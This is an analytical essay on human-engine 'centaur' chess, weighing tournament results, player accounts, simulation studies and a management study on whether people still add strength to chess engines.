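Regan attributes the split to the CEGT matches, whose engines did much better on average error than those in the other computer events. These engines also had two hours for the first 40 moves, compared with 70 minutes in most freestyle events. Freestyle teams may have scored well on matching because many of them consulted several engines and played the move the engines agreed on, which a later engine would probably choose too.

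The study's advantage is that it doesn't depend on who won. Regan used Rybka 3 in an earlier version, but many of the teams had played with Rybka, so he repeated the work with Stockfish, which existed during the tournaments only as an ancestor called Glaurung. He acknowledges that Stockfish spent much less time on each move than the players did, rarely more than 20 seconds, but argues that it can still distinguish better play from worse. That is plausible for averages, but when a team overrides its engine with a move whose strength Stockfish can't detect at depth 19, both measures count the move as a mistake.

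His figures don't isolate the human contribution either. The 850 freestyle performances cover whole tournaments, including entrants who let an engine play alone. Freestyle players could also all choose the strongest engine available, and many chose Rybka, whereas a computer championship is played between different programs, most of them weaker. Freestyle could therefore have the higher matching rate even if no player ever improved on an engine's move.

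### What else could explain the centaurs' wins

In the freestyle tournaments, a centaur's win over an unattended engine is evidence of synergy only if the two had similar machines, engines and books, and they usually didn't. In the third final, two teams had computers that could run eight search threads at once, while others had ordinary dual-processor machines. ZackS won with modest PCs, but Nielsen, who came second in the fourth event on borrowed hardware, wrote that he would not have had much chance in that final without it.

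He had borrowed it from Rajlich, who lent him his best machine again for the fifth final, which Nielsen won, as Nickel's *Freestyle Chess* (2007) reports. Rajlich won the third and sixth events with his own engine, and Zor_champ won the second with Hydra, which was not for sale. So in four of the five events from the second to the sixth, the winner had written a leading engine, was using that author's computer, or had an engine that nobody else could buy. An author also knows the engine's faults better than other users and can run unreleased versions. This is a human contribution of a kind, but much of it comes from writing the engine, so one can't expect it from someone using another person's engine.

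Entrants also chose whether to play as centaurs. The most committed teams, with the best books and the most preparation, tended to be centaurs, which would make centaurs look stronger even if their interventions added nothing. During the second event, 25 entrants switched between centaur and engine play. Some centaurs wanted relief from the stress of a qualifier that meant eight hours at the screen for four consecutive rounds, and some engine players were dissatisfied with their programs. In the fourth final, the Finnish entrant Icy45 switched to engine-only play after scoring 2 out of 6. Such a switch can put a centaur's bad results and an engine's better ones, or the reverse, under the same name.

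Even with equal equipment and random assignment, the number of games would have been too small. Between equal opponents the average score per game is ½, so a draw adds nothing to the variance and a decisive game adds (½)², or ¼. If a share d of the games end in draws,

variance of one game's score = (1 − d) / 4.

In the second final 54% of games ended in draws, which gives each game's score a variance of 0.115 and a standard deviation of about 0.34. The standard error of an entrant's average score over n games is then 0.34/√n, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. An interval of plus or minus 0.03, or about 20 Elo points, therefore takes about 510 games. It takes about 280 games at the third final's draw rate of 75%, and about 700 at the second qualifier's 37%. Comparing two entrants with the same precision takes about twice as many games from each.

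By July 2007 no team on the freestyle rating list had played more than 66 games. Over 66 games, the margin of error on a team's average score per game is about 0.08, or nearly 60 Elo points, so a human-engine synergy of 20 or 30 points would be too small to detect.

The series as a whole did have enough games, since the list was based on 2,445. Pooling them would require knowing whether a person had intervened in each game and what hardware each side had used, and the organisers did not collect this consistently. When Nickel met Mission Control in the fifth round of the sixth qualifier, he could not tell whether he was playing an engine or a centaur, because the list of players didn't include this.

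## How a weaker human can improve a stronger engine

The tournament results don't show how much the centaurs added, but some of the players described what they did at the board. The most useful account comes from Dagh Nielsen, who won the fifth freestyle final as Flying Saucers. He was a 30-year-old Danish mathematician rated 2163, a good club player but far weaker than Rybka, the engine he used. Nickel published his report on the event, and Nielsen annotated five of his games, concentrating on the moments when he thought human input had mattered.

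A weaker player can help a stronger one only if the two make different mistakes. Even if Nielsen made ten mistakes for every one of Rybka's, he could improve its play by recognising that one and keeping his own ten out of the game. He wrote that the key was to know which lines the engine neglects and which kinds of position it misjudges.

### Plans beyond the engine's search depth

An engine's score doesn't reflect gains that come after the point where its search stops. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, gives an example from the 2004 world championship match between Vladimir Kramnik and Peter Leko. Kramnik had prepared an opening line with an engine, which at first showed him winning because of a far-advanced pawn. A longer search showed that Leko's attack would give checkmate first, and Leko won the game. Modern engines easily find that the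 attack wins.

Nielsen used the same weakness in the first round of the fifth qualifier. At move 23 his game looked like a draw. He knew that Rybka and most other engines had trouble judging pawn endings many moves ahead, and he had two pawns against one on the queenside, which could decide such an ending. He looked for a way to exchange the other pieces and found a rook check at move 28 that led to the exchange of the queens and all four rooks, leaving him with a winning ending. None of the engines he tested found the check to be strong within a reasonable time.

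Nielsen's contribution was to suspect that this position deserved a long look, since he could check the moves themselves with the engine. He was also lucky that his opponent went wrong at move 25, when, according to Nielsen, taking a pawn with the queen would have drawn. He had minutes to find the idea, whereas correspondence players such as Jon Edwards have days.

### Positions the engine misjudges

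In some positions, such as fortresses, more search barely helps. In a fortress, the weaker side has set up a blockade that the stronger side can't break. The game is a draw, but every line the engine examines ends with the stronger side still ahead in material, so the score stays high at any depth the engine can reach.

An engine that scores its own position as better will avoid a draw, even if every alternative is bad. The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura exploited this in 2008 against Rybka, then the top engine. He closed the position and offered sacrifices until Rybka pressed too hard and lost.

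Zahavy and colleagues tested AlphaZero on 53 positions of this sort, including one that the mathematician Roger Penrose devised in 2017, in which Black has much stronger pieces but White can easily hold the draw. AlphaZero solved under 4% of them, even with a million simulated lines of play per position. After playing practice games against itself from the same positions, it solved 96%. It had failed at first because its training had not included such positions, and a person who can recognise a blockade could have corrected it.

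In a 2021 study, the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson tested Leela Chess Zero on fortresses. The engine did better when he considered several of its preferred moves instead of only the first and guided it through the stages of the position, much as a centaur does. However, chess players had chosen or composed Penrose's position and similar ones to confuse computers, and few real games reach anything like them.

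Smaller misjudgements come up more often. Rybka was known to overrate advances of the rook's pawn against a castled king. In the eighth round of the final, ZackS made such an advance against Nielsen at move 16. Nielsen thought they might have played it because Rybka scored it favourably. He had examined the advance four moves earlier and decided it was no threat, and he went on to win. Knowing this fault helped him against opponents who probably also used Rybka.

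### Choosing between engines that disagree

A person can also let engines propose all the moves. Ingo Althöfer, a German mathematician, began testing this in 1985 with a system he called 3-Hirn ("three brains"), which consisted of two chess programs and himself. If both programs proposed the same move, he had to play it. If they differed, he had to choose one of the two. He also decided when the programs should stop calculating. According to *Computer-Aided Game Play and Computer Cheating*, Althöfer and Timo Klaustermeyer introduced the idea of freestyle chess in 2004.

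*AEGON news 2*, a Usenet post by Whittington (1996), lists the results up to 1995. Althöfer's own rating was around 1900 to 1950 throughout. In 1985 his two programs were rated 1500 each, and the team performed at 1720 over 20 games. He had improved on the programs by 220 points, so the human contribution was positive. The team was still weaker than he was, because the rules kept him from playing his own moves, so synergy was negative.

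From 1989 on, both programs were stronger than Althöfer. In the five events up to 1995, the team performed between 75 and 290 points above the stronger program, averaging about 200 when weighted by number of games. The events included only 53 games, which gives a standard error of about 35 points, so a gain of 200 is too large to be luck, although the programs' ratings may have been inaccurate. In 1997 or 1998, Althöfer tried a variant in which each program listed several moves and he could choose any of them. Althöfer (1998) reports that this team beat the grandmaster Artur Yusupov 5–3 in games with a shuffled starting position.

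A player rated 1900 could plausibly improve on a stronger engine this way because both proposed moves had already passed a program's check for tactical blunders. He only had to judge which one fitted the position better, and programs of that time were poor at long-term judgement.

Freestyle teams disagreed about whether several engines were worth using. Etaoin Shrdlu, the Czech team that shared third place in the fifth final, ran about five. Rybka was their main engine, but they took ideas from the others and sometimes relied mainly on another engine in a particular type of position. Nielsen had used more than one engine before but chose only Rybka for this event. He accepted that a second engine might find a strong move sooner, but he doubted that it would improve his decisions much once he knew how to interpret the first. He also lacked the hardware and experience to run two different engines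 at once.

### Steering towards suitable positions

Knowing how an engine handles a position is useful only if that position arises, so centaurs try to influence what kind of game they get. Nielsen took this far in his first-round win in the final, against the Italian team Rodo. He had prepared a new 24th move months earlier. At move 26 he gave up a rook for a bishop, and in return White's queen and king had almost no freedom to move. He thought no engine would find this move or rate it highly, and his opponents at first wondered whether he had slipped with the mouse.

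Nielsen wrote that under analysis, the evaluation falls from +0.50 to 0.00 or below in line after line. His opponents had to discover this during the game. They spent 20 minutes on one move, which left them with about 25, while Nielsen still had a full hour. He was still following his preparation at move 34, and they resigned after move 37.

The line worked partly because it was a surprise. Etaoin Shrdlu copied the new 24th move in the second round and was lucky to draw, because its opponent's opening book already contained a strong reply. In the fifth round another team tried the line against Rodo and lost. As with the line ZackS prepared in 2005, an engine could have played Nielsen's moves from its opening book, so the win is mainly evidence for the value of preparation.

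A team's hardware also affects which positions suit it. Nickel, who played in the same final, played sharp tactical lines with an eight-core computer. He later thought he had been deceiving himself a bit, because opening preparation mattered more than the computer in those lines. He found fast hardware less of an advantage in quiet positions, where players have to work out their own plans. A team with a slow computer would therefore do well to play quietly. Yuri Solodovnichenko, a Ukrainian grandmaster with an ordinary dual-core machine, played the same sharp openings. He scored 2½ out of 9, and Nickel thought the slower computer was part of the reason.

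### Dividing the thinking time

A centaur has to divide both its clock time and its computing power. Nielsen ran Rybka on two computers. The faster one reported only its best move, so it searched as deeply as possible and showed him hidden threats early. His own, slower computer reported the best two, three or four moves, which showed him whether a position offered one playable move or several. An engine loses strength when it reports several moves, and this arrangement avoided most of that loss.

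His game against ZackS shows how he used the clock. By move 43 he had 19 minutes left and ZackS had 7 or 8. At move 45 he decided he had to find a forced win or risk a draw, and he spent nearly 13 minutes on the move. He worked out a line as far as move 58, a rook move that kept White's king from becoming active, and then played moves 46 to 58 in 21 seconds or less each. ZackS had to find its defence with a few minutes left.

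He admitted that he didn't know whether an engine alone would have done worse from that position. The same uncertainty applies to every example above, because nobody replayed the positions without the human. Players are also more likely to annotate the games in which their ideas worked.

### A simulated centaur

Shoresh and Loewenstein could play as many games as they liked, but their team included no human. In place of a human player rated about 1900, they used Maia, which imitates human players. Its partner was Leela, a network trained only by playing against itself. Neither looked ahead, so each proposed the move its network rated best, and a selector chose between the two moves when they differed.

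Shoresh and Loewenstein compared three selectors. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish 11, which was set to search one half-move deep. The games started from 500 opening positions, and each team played every position once as White and once as Black.

- The expert was Stockfish 14, a newer version, which scored both proposals and took the better one. They tried it at search depths from 1 to 15.
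- The trained selector was a network that saw the position but not the proposed moves. To train it, they took positions in which Maia and Leela disagreed, played each proposal out to the end of the game with the current selector in charge, and used the results to train the next version.
- The approximate oracle had a copy of the opponent. It played out both proposals against that copy, with the better team member making all the later moves, and chose whichever led to the better result.

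The last column of the table converts each score into an Elo difference from Maia.

| Who decides the moves | Score per game | Elo relative to Maia |
|---|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 | −36 |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 | 0 |
| Expert selector, depth 1 | 0.4775 | +55 |
| Expert selector, best result at greater depth | 0.501 | +71 |
| Trained selector | 0.5435 | +101 |
| Approximate oracle | 0.799 | +311 |

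All three selectors produced a large amount of synergy. The trained selector's lead of 0.04 over the best expert is less certain. The difference between two scores from 1,000 games each has a standard error of about 0.02, so the lead is around two standard errors.

**A stronger expert barely helps.** At depth 15 the expert was much stronger than Maia and Leela, but it could only choose between their two proposals, and both might be poor. It also scored each proposal as if it would play the rest of the game itself, when Maia and Leela would.

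Suppose the expert would score 0.9 on average after move A, a sharp sacrifice that demands exact play, and 0.7 after the quiet move B. Maia and Leela would misplay the position after A and score 0.3, but would score 0.5 after B. The expert chooses A, and the team does worse. More search only makes the expert more certain that A is good when an expert plays the moves that follow. Shoresh and Loewenstein call this the curse of knowledge. A centaur whose engine keeps searching at every move suffers less from it, because strong play follows the chosen move.

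The trained selector seems to have learned something about its two players. Shoresh and Loewenstein looked at which squares the network weighted most and found that it favoured pieces over empty squares and attacked pieces over unattacked ones. It gave no special weight to the moves that Maia or Leela would propose, so it was probably not judging them.

They then looked for rules that a person could use, such as trusting Leela when there is more material on the board. No single feature they tested explained much. A large network given only these features scored 0.47, which was better than Maia alone, but a simple weighted sum of them always picked the same player. Experiments in the early 1980s had found that machines were better at tactics and people at positional play, especially pawn structures, but that rule of thumb did not separate Maia from Leela.

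Shoresh and Loewenstein kept Maia the same and paired it with three successively stronger versions of Leela. They strengthened the opponent too, so that Leela alone kept scoring about 0.5. With the weakest Leela, the expert and the trained selector both still produced synergy, and the expert produced more. Neither produced any with the two stronger versions, but the approximate oracle still produced a good deal with all three.

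The proposed explanation for the difference between the oracle and the other selectors is that Maia, the weaker player, still got a small number of important decisions right. The oracle found these decisions and otherwise rarely chose Maia. The other selectors could not tell them apart from the many positions in which Maia was wrong.

The oracle's success is less encouraging for people than it sounds, because whenever its two players disagreed, it could try both moves against the actual opponent and see what happened. Any two players who often propose different moves would give it many chances to find a win, even if neither played like a human. Shoresh and Loewenstein did not run the oracle with two engine-like players, a test that would show how much of its gain came from Maia's human style.

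Maia matches human moves more than half the time, and in these games it showed some known human habits, such as a liking for captures and checks. But it didn't think ahead, as a real player rated 1900 does. Real centaurs can discuss a move, ask the engine to search further, play a move that nobody had proposed, or spend more time on a hard position. The simulation therefore leaves out most of the methods in Nielsen's account.

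The engine side was also weaker than a real engine because Leela played without search. The trained selector learned to handle one pair of players against one opponent, whereas Nielsen faced nine different opponents in the final. The simulation is good evidence that choosing between players gets harder as the gap between them widens. It is much weaker evidence of how wide the gap can be before a person who uses all the other methods becomes useless.

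### The arithmetic of overriding

A numerical example shows the difficulty the selectors had. Suppose a person and an engine disagree 100 times, the engine is right in 95 of these cases, and each correct choice is worth 0.1 point more than the wrong one. Always following the engine scores 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 point less than choosing perfectly.

Suppose the person spots and overrides 4 of the engine's 5 errors, gaining 0.4 point. Each time they overrule the engine when it is right, they lose 0.1 point, so they gain overall only if they do this in fewer than 4 of the other 95 cases (about 4.2%). If they do it 3 times, the net gain is 0.1 point over 100 disagreements. At ten disagreements a game, that is 0.01 point per game, or about 7 Elo points.

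In general, let p be the share of disagreements in which the engine is right, h the share of its errors that the person overrides, and f the share of its correct choices that the person overrides. If every choice is worth the same, overriding helps only if

f < h × (1 − p) / p.

With p = 0.95, the person has to be 19 times as likely to override the engine when it is wrong as when it is right. In the next table, h stays at 4 out of 5 and p varies.

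| Engine right in | Errors the person corrects, per 100 disagreements | Limit on wrong overrides, as a share of the engine's correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of disagreements | 16 | 20% |
| 90% | 8 | 8.9% |
| 95% | 4 | 4.2% |
| 99% | 0.8 | 0.8% |

As engines improve, a person can start to hurt the team without getting any worse. Someone who wrongly overrules the engine 3% of the time helps an engine that is right in 95% of disagreements but harms one that is right in 99%.

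The limit rises in proportion to the ratio between what a correct override gains and what a wrong one loses. If correcting an engine error gains 0.3 point and a wrong override loses 0.1, the limit at 95% rises from 4.2% to 12.6%. This could happen if the person overrides only when they recognise a blockade, since mistaking a drawn position for a won one can lose half a point, while playing the second-best quiet move often loses nothing. The limit is lower for someone who overrides in tactical positions, because one oversight can lose the game.

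Nielsen could also avoid wrongly overriding Rybka by entering the move he had in mind, letting the engine search from there, and dropping the idea if the score fell. A bad idea then wasted only time. This check works for plans beyond the search depth, where entering the right move lets the engine search far enough to find the benefit. It fails in a fortress, because the engine's score is itself wrong there.

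### Programs that do the selecting

In February 2024, the economist Tyler Cowen argued in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* that a program had taken over the human's job in a centaur team. That job, he wrote, had usually been to choose which engine to follow when engines disagreed, rather than to add chess judgement. Engines then became so strong that choosing between them no longer made sense. Now that there were strong engines of different kinds, the choice mattered again, but a program was making it. His history fits Etaoin Shrdlu better than Nielsen, who won with a single engine.

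For the new selector he quoted Quanta Magazine's *AI System Beats Chess Puzzles With ‘Artificial Brainstorming’*, which reports on the work of Zahavy and colleagues. They trained a team of ten AlphaZero players within one network, using an extra input to specify which of the ten should play. Player 0 trained only to win. The other nine also earned a reward for steering games into positions unlike those of the most similar teammate. The reward contains the factor

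1 − (D/L)³,

where D is the distance between the two players' average piece placements and L is a target distance. The factor is positive while the players are too alike and zero at the target. Beyond the target it turns negative, so the players don't become different at the expense of playing well. The whole team played the same total number of training games as a single AlphaZero.

The players specialised. Player 0 was the best overall but not the best in any one opening. The researchers played the team against the original AlphaZero from 74 openings that gave one side a large advantage, at about a tenth of a second per move, and repeated every game 500 times.

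| Who plays for the team | Score against AlphaZero | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| Player 0 in every opening | 54.25% | 29.6 |
| Player chosen for each opening | 57.18% | 50.3 |
| Best player for each opening, known in hindsight | 58.6% | 60.3 |

Selection added about 21 Elo points over the best single player, roughly two-thirds of what perfect hindsight would have added. For each opening, the program looked up how every player had scored in the other 499 repetitions, picked one of the top scorers, and let that player play the whole game. It did not choose between conflicting moves during a game, so its method is closer to opening preparation, like the hundreds of engine games that ZackS used to test a variation, than to the choices that Cowen described.

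In the puzzle tests, the program chose a player for each position. All ten players searched the puzzle separately, and a rule then compared their results. The simplest rule took the player with the highest score for its own best move. The rule used most often took the lowest-scoring player among those close to the highest score, to guard against overconfidence. In the largest run, this rule solved 9 percentage points more than player 0 on a set of 200 puzzles collected by computer-chess enthusiasts. On the Penrose set it did no better than player 0. It also often failed to pick the right player, missing many solutions that at least one player had found.

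Two methods that used less computation did not help. Choosing a player before any search did no better than always using player 0, and switching between players within a single search also performed badly. The gain in the puzzles therefore required ten searches instead of one. In tests with smaller teams of up to five, different players solved more puzzles than the same number of runs of the best player, so the variety itself was useful.

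These experiments show that a program can do the selecting and gain from it. No person took part, so they don't show that it selects better than a person would, and they don't involve engines as different as Stockfish and AlphaZero. The gain may also shrink at slower speeds. Over 3,233 opening positions, the ten players chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position when each searched 400 simulated lines, the setting used in the matches. With 100,000 lines they chose only 1.65, which gives a selector fewer moves to choose from.

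## Freestyle chess after 2008 and the claim that the human no longer helps

In 2024 Cowen wrote on Marginal Revolution that engines had for years been too strong for centaur play to make sense. He had done a lot to popularise the opposite view, and his book *Average Is Over* (2013) treated freestyle chess as a model of how people would work with machines. His post cited no match or tournament to support the change. The most relevant results come from the Infinity Chess server, where centaurs and unattended engines competed in the same events for prize money in 2014 and 2017.

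### Cowen's case in 2013

The book's argument starts from the claim, as Kirkus Reviews summarized it, that even a minimally competent player with a computer could reliably beat a grandmaster. That was true, but by 2013 the computer could do it alone. Cowen drew a lesson for work in general about the ability to "mix technical knowledge with solving real world problems," according to Farnam Street, a blog that reprinted part of an interview with him.

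According to the notes to his freestyle chapter, Cowen took his information on the 2005 tournaments from ChessBase's report on ZackS. He also relied on a profile of Anson Williams, a London software developer whose team had won the seventh PAL/CSS event. Williams's record was better evidence than ZackS's single win. His team won 23 games, drew 27 and lost one over four tournaments, according to Cowen's figures, which Optum (2014) repeats in an article on centaur chess.

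That is 36½ points out of 51, or 0.72 per game, a lead of about 160 Elo points over the opposition. The standard error is about 0.04, so luck can't explain the lead. But the opponents had their own engines, books and computers, so the score doesn't separate Williams's contribution from that of his equipment. To measure what he added, somebody would have had to enter his machines with his opening book and let them play without human help.

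Cowen also gave Nakamura as an example of a human who weakened the team. Nakamura had beaten Rybka in 2008 by blocking the position, but he did badly when he tried freestyle. He had boasted that his brain was better than Rybka on six days out of seven, and Cowen thought he trusted the machine too little. That is a plausible explanation of one player's results.

### Centaurs against engines in 2014

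The Freestyle Battle of 2014 is the best test of centaurs against engines after the PAL/CSS series. Thirty invited entrants all played each other between February and April, with 90 minutes per side plus 15 seconds per move and $20,000 in prizes. Before each round, entrants could choose to play as a centaur or let an engine play automatically. Sixteen always played as centaurs, nine usually did, three usually let an engine play and two always did.

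Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, counted the results between the two groups after 18 of the 29 rounds. The centaurs led 53½–42½, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses.

| Engine playing alone | Games against centaurs | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 8 | 26 | 14 | 0.44 |
| Cryptic (private) | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Houdini 4 | 13 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 0.31 |
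| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| All | 96 | 13 | 59 | 24 | 0.44 |

The centaurs' score of 0.557 corresponds to a lead of 40 Elo points. They had White in 54 of the 96 games, which helped them a little. Weighting both colours equally lowers their score to 0.544, a lead of about 31 points, with a standard error of 0.03 on the score. The centaurs were probably ahead, but an advantage of one and a half standard errors is weak evidence.

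Nickel thought the centaurs' advantage came mainly from the opening. They scored 65% with White and about 44% with Black, so he concluded that their superiority almost vanished when they got no opening advantage. I doubt that the figures support this. White usually scores better than Black, and the engines scored even less with Black, 35%. The centaurs outscored the engines by 9 percentage points with each colour, and the two differences must be equal because they come from the same games.

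Hardware varied a lot. Most participants ran two PCs, typically with four or six cores each, while about a dozen machines had 16 or 24 cores. Two participants from Abu Dhabi ran Cryptic, a private engine sponsored by Zorchamp, the winner of the second PAL/CSS event. According to Nickel, Zorchamp's own computer had two Xeon processors with 20 cores each. Cryptic scored evenly against the centaurs, while the other engines together scored 0.42. Enough hardware may have made up for the lack of a human, but with 30 games the difference could be luck.

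Nine regular centaurs sometimes let an engine play alone because they had other obligations that evening. These games would make a good comparison with their centaur games, since the owner was the same and presumably so were the computers and opening book, but Nickel doesn't report them separately.

He wrote that the answer to whether humans added anything had been "yes, but..." in the years of the PAL/CSS events, and that by 2014 it was no longer so clear. He listed advantages on both sides. A centaur can compare several engines, divide the work among helpers and aim for positions that the opposing engine handles badly. An unattended engine loses no time on operating the computer and keeps calculating while its opponent thinks. It also leaves the opening book with more time than it started with, because of the 15-second increments.

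### Winning moves and mouse slips

One game from the ninth round shows how a centaur can fail by trusting its engines. Erdogan Günes, playing Black against William Fuller, could have forced a win with a queen check at move 34. The win required a rook sacrifice whose benefit appeared only about ten moves later. His engines rated the check as a draw at best, so he exchanged pieces and drew.

Nickel later tested the position on a four-core PC. Houdini 4 took 80 minutes to rank the check as the best move, and Stockfish took three minutes. When he entered the check and the next few moves by hand, Stockfish needed only about half a minute to evaluate the position as probably winning for Black. A person who suspected that the check was worth examining could therefore have found the win in time, but so could another engine. While Günes spent three and a half minutes on the move, Fuller noticed that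 his own copy of Komodo was already analysing the check.

People also make errors that have nothing to do with chess. Juan Molina, a Spanish centaur who finished sixth, listed 15 games that ended oddly, out of the 435 in a full event. Molina (2014), in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, counted five in which the blunder clearly changed the result. Seven of the 15 involved a mouse slip or a wrongly entered move, and two involved engine bugs. Once he allowed for these games, the first two players were no longer far ahead of the third.

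Mouse slips count against the human in a comparison of results, because they lose points and an engine that enters its own moves can't make them. But they aren't evidence about the human's judgement, because a better interface would prevent most of them.

### What the leading teams said about their own part

Williams won the event under the name Intagrand, with 20½ points out of 29. Alvin Alcala of the Philippines came second with 19½, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). Alcala played alone, while Williams had three helpers. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* (Ang, 2014) names them as Yingheng Chen, Nelson Hernandez and David Evans, a former freestyle champion.

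Williams didn't respond to requests for an interview, so the best account of his role comes from Hernandez, the team's data analyst. Hernandez told Optum that he had collected games every day for more than ten years. By 2014 the team had tens of millions of games played by people and computers, and used its own software to rank the moves in a given position. The team did this work before playing its own games, and an unattended engine could have used much of it.

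Hernandez described Williams's skill at the board as taking in information from several sources faster than anyone else and staying calm while the clock ran. None of the three team members profiled in the article considered themselves accomplished players. Hernandez said that good hardware and software were "absolutely more important" than the human, and that chess knowledge was useful but not enough as a main strength. The team had played two grandmasters and beaten both. Hernandez credits Williams with speed and discipline rather than better ideas than the engine's, which is a different contribution from the one Nielsen described in 2007. But this is one teammate's view, and he had no way of knowing how many points Williams's decisions were worth.

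### The draws of 2017

By then some of the prize money was going to engines playing without humans. Infinity Chess held a Team Cup for engines in 2015, with eight teams of four and €24,000 in prizes. The forum user Steamhammer, in *Final Report on Infinity Chess Team Cup 2015*, called it the first paid event of its kind. Centaurs returned for the Ultimate Challenge of 2017, which offered $20,000 and had about 80 entrants.

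Molina took part as Ozymandias and posted his own calculations on the forum TalkChess. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, his interim list gave Zor, an entry labelled as an engine, a performance rating of 2600, the highest apart from an entry that had played only one game. Soloman, another entry without a centaur label, had 2594, and three centaurs followed at 2589, 2588 and 2587. With 20 games each and 89% draws, each rating has a standard error of about 26 points, so the differences among these five are too small to rank them.

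The whole list is more useful because it gives every entrant's points and games separately for each way of playing. Centaurs always average half a point per game against each other, so any difference from half in their combined score must come from their games against engines. Together they scored 209½ out of 425, 3 points below half. If pairings were random, about 300 of those games were against engines, and a 3-point deficit over 300 games is about one standard error.

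Two of the weakest centaurs, sunnytown and olivierevan, finished a combined 5½ points below a 50% score, so the rest of the group scored slightly above 50%. Overall, the results look like a tie between centaurs and engines, and they rule out an average advantage as large as the 2014 score suggested.

The data have problems. Ozymandias found eight entries with the wrong label for one round, including centaurs that the server's database listed as engines. He says the organisers responded by deleting all the labels. He also corrected some results, mostly by counting games lost through a mouse slip as draws, which removes one of the disadvantages of having a person at the board.

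Participants disagreed slightly about what the event meant. In a later thread, *$20,000 ICUC*, Ozymandias agreed that a centaur plays better than an engine and said that the two best performers were centaurs. But he called the difference negligible and described playing as a centaur as more a question of style than of strength. Jef Kaan, who had played as a centaur, gave two reasons for doing better that way. He said Stockfish still had positional flaws, so he could pick an aggressive move from another engine when he sensed an attack. He also said his opening book was in a format he couldn't use in engine mode, which is a software problem rather than a human strength. Ozymandias replied that in both of Kaan's wins the opponent had played the opening badly.

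Thomas Zipproth, who maintained the opening book Cerebellum, thought most wins in the event came from book errors or weak opponents. He wrote that the best engines on fast hardware often played nearly flawless games and reached a drawn endgame. Better computers also seem to have stopped helping much. In the same discussion, *$20,000 ICUC*, Ozymandias reported that his desktop PC, with a slightly overclocked Intel 5820K, had performed nearly as well as servers with many cores. He attributed the draws to Stockfish combined with deep opening books. He also noted that an engine-only event that August, with 12 minutes per side, ended with more than 90% draws.

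If nine games in ten are draws, a player who wins all the rest scores only 0.55 points per game, equivalent to a lead of 35 Elo points. So the 2017 result supports the conclusion that extra strength from any source, whether a person or more processors, had become hard to turn into points against well-prepared opponents. This is a weaker conclusion than "the human adds nothing".

### Who wins when everyone has an engine

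The largest study of people in centaur and engine chess is by Krakowski and colleagues, management scholars who used chess to ask what happens to a person's competitive advantage when everyone can buy the same machine. From the people they had identified in centaur and engine tournaments, they kept the FIDE members and added their ordinary tournament games from 2000 to 2017. This gave them 112 players from 39 federations.

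| | Ordinary chess | Centaur chess | Engine chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in the main analysis | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Share of draws | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Average length, counting each side's turns | 80 | 100 | 140 |
| Effect of a higher chess rating | 22 points more likely to win, 16 less likely to lose | almost none | none found |
| Effect of more skill with engines | not applicable | 7.6 points more likely to win | 8.4 points less likely to lose |

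The effects in the table are changes in percentage points for a player rated one standard deviation higher, which is 183 Elo points for chess ratings. The analysis estimates the chance of a win, draw or loss from the player's rating, holding constant the opponent's rating, the colour, the year and other features of the game.

A player's rating matters a great deal in ordinary chess, but in centaur chess it had no detectable effect on winning and only a small effect on losing. The paper gives the effect on losing as 0.01%, which I take to be per rating point, as with its other estimates. If so, it is about 2 percentage points per standard deviation, compared with 16 in ordinary chess. The paper reports no effect in engine chess, but the sample was tiny.

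The engine's rating didn't predict results either. Krakowski and colleagues had engine ratings for 499 centaur games and 74 engine games, and found no relationship between rating and winning or losing in either set. They also ran a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit a model with the effect and one without it, and judged the evidence against any non-trivial effect to be strong to very strong.

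Engine strength can matter, since Stockfish 17.1 would take about 97% of the points from Rybka 4.1. It didn't separate the competitors in this study, probably because nearly all of them used one of the few best engines of the year, which were free or cost about $60. The result for chess ratings needs the same caution. The players averaged a little over 1800 and the engines 3155, and a gap of 183 points between two people so far below their engines may be too small to show in the results. But the finding on ratings did hold for 2005 to 2008, when more strong players took part. The average rating of the centaurs was 2462 in 2005 and 1928 in 2014.

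Krakowski and colleagues think strong players left because their skill had lost its value. But in 2014 Nickel thought masters had done poorly in the early events because they knew too little about computers. He thought they had since learned a lot and could hope to win prizes with some training.

Skill with engines, rated from a person's earlier results, did predict the outcome. The effect was clear for winning centaur games (p = 0.0001) and less clear for losing engine games (p = 0.035). The printed numbers for engine games are also inconsistent. The marginal effect of −0.037 per rating point and the stated standard deviation of 19.60 imply a fall of 73 percentage points per standard deviation, rather than 8.4. Either one of these figures is a misprint or the engine ratings had a much smaller spread.

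They also counted how many different engines each person had used before, a measure that doesn't depend on past results. People who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games. They found background information on 12 of the 20 tournament winners, and ten of those 12 had studied computer science, data science or software engineering. Only six of the 12 had an official chess rating, and their average was 1994. Since the main sample contains only FIDE members, it probably leaves out some of the most successful centaurs.

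### What the study can and cannot show

The paper concludes that people still matter because human skill with machines creates lasting differences in performance. It calls this "complementation". In the theory that Krakowski and colleagues use, a resource gives an advantage if competitors have unequal amounts of it and can't easily copy it. Skill with engines meets that test if some operators are better than others. Readers could easily confuse this with synergy, which requires a person with an engine to beat the engine left alone. No one in the sample competed without an operator, since a person had chosen and prepared even the unattended engines.

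Draws rise from 39% to 54% to 77% as the human withdraws, but much of the step from 54% to 77% is probably due to when the games were played. The engine tournaments in the sample all took place between 2014 and 2016, while the centaur games go back to 2005, when engines were much weaker. In the 2014 Freestyle Battle, where everyone played at the same time with the same generation of engines, centaurs drew 72.5% of their games with each other and 61% of their games with engines.

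The study classifies games by tournament and counts the PAL/CSS events as centaur chess, although many entrants in them let their engines play alone. So it can't separate games in which a person intervened from those in which nobody did. Its data also end in 2017, just before Leela Chess Zero appeared and three years before Stockfish adopted a neural network.

### From "little" to "only a liability"

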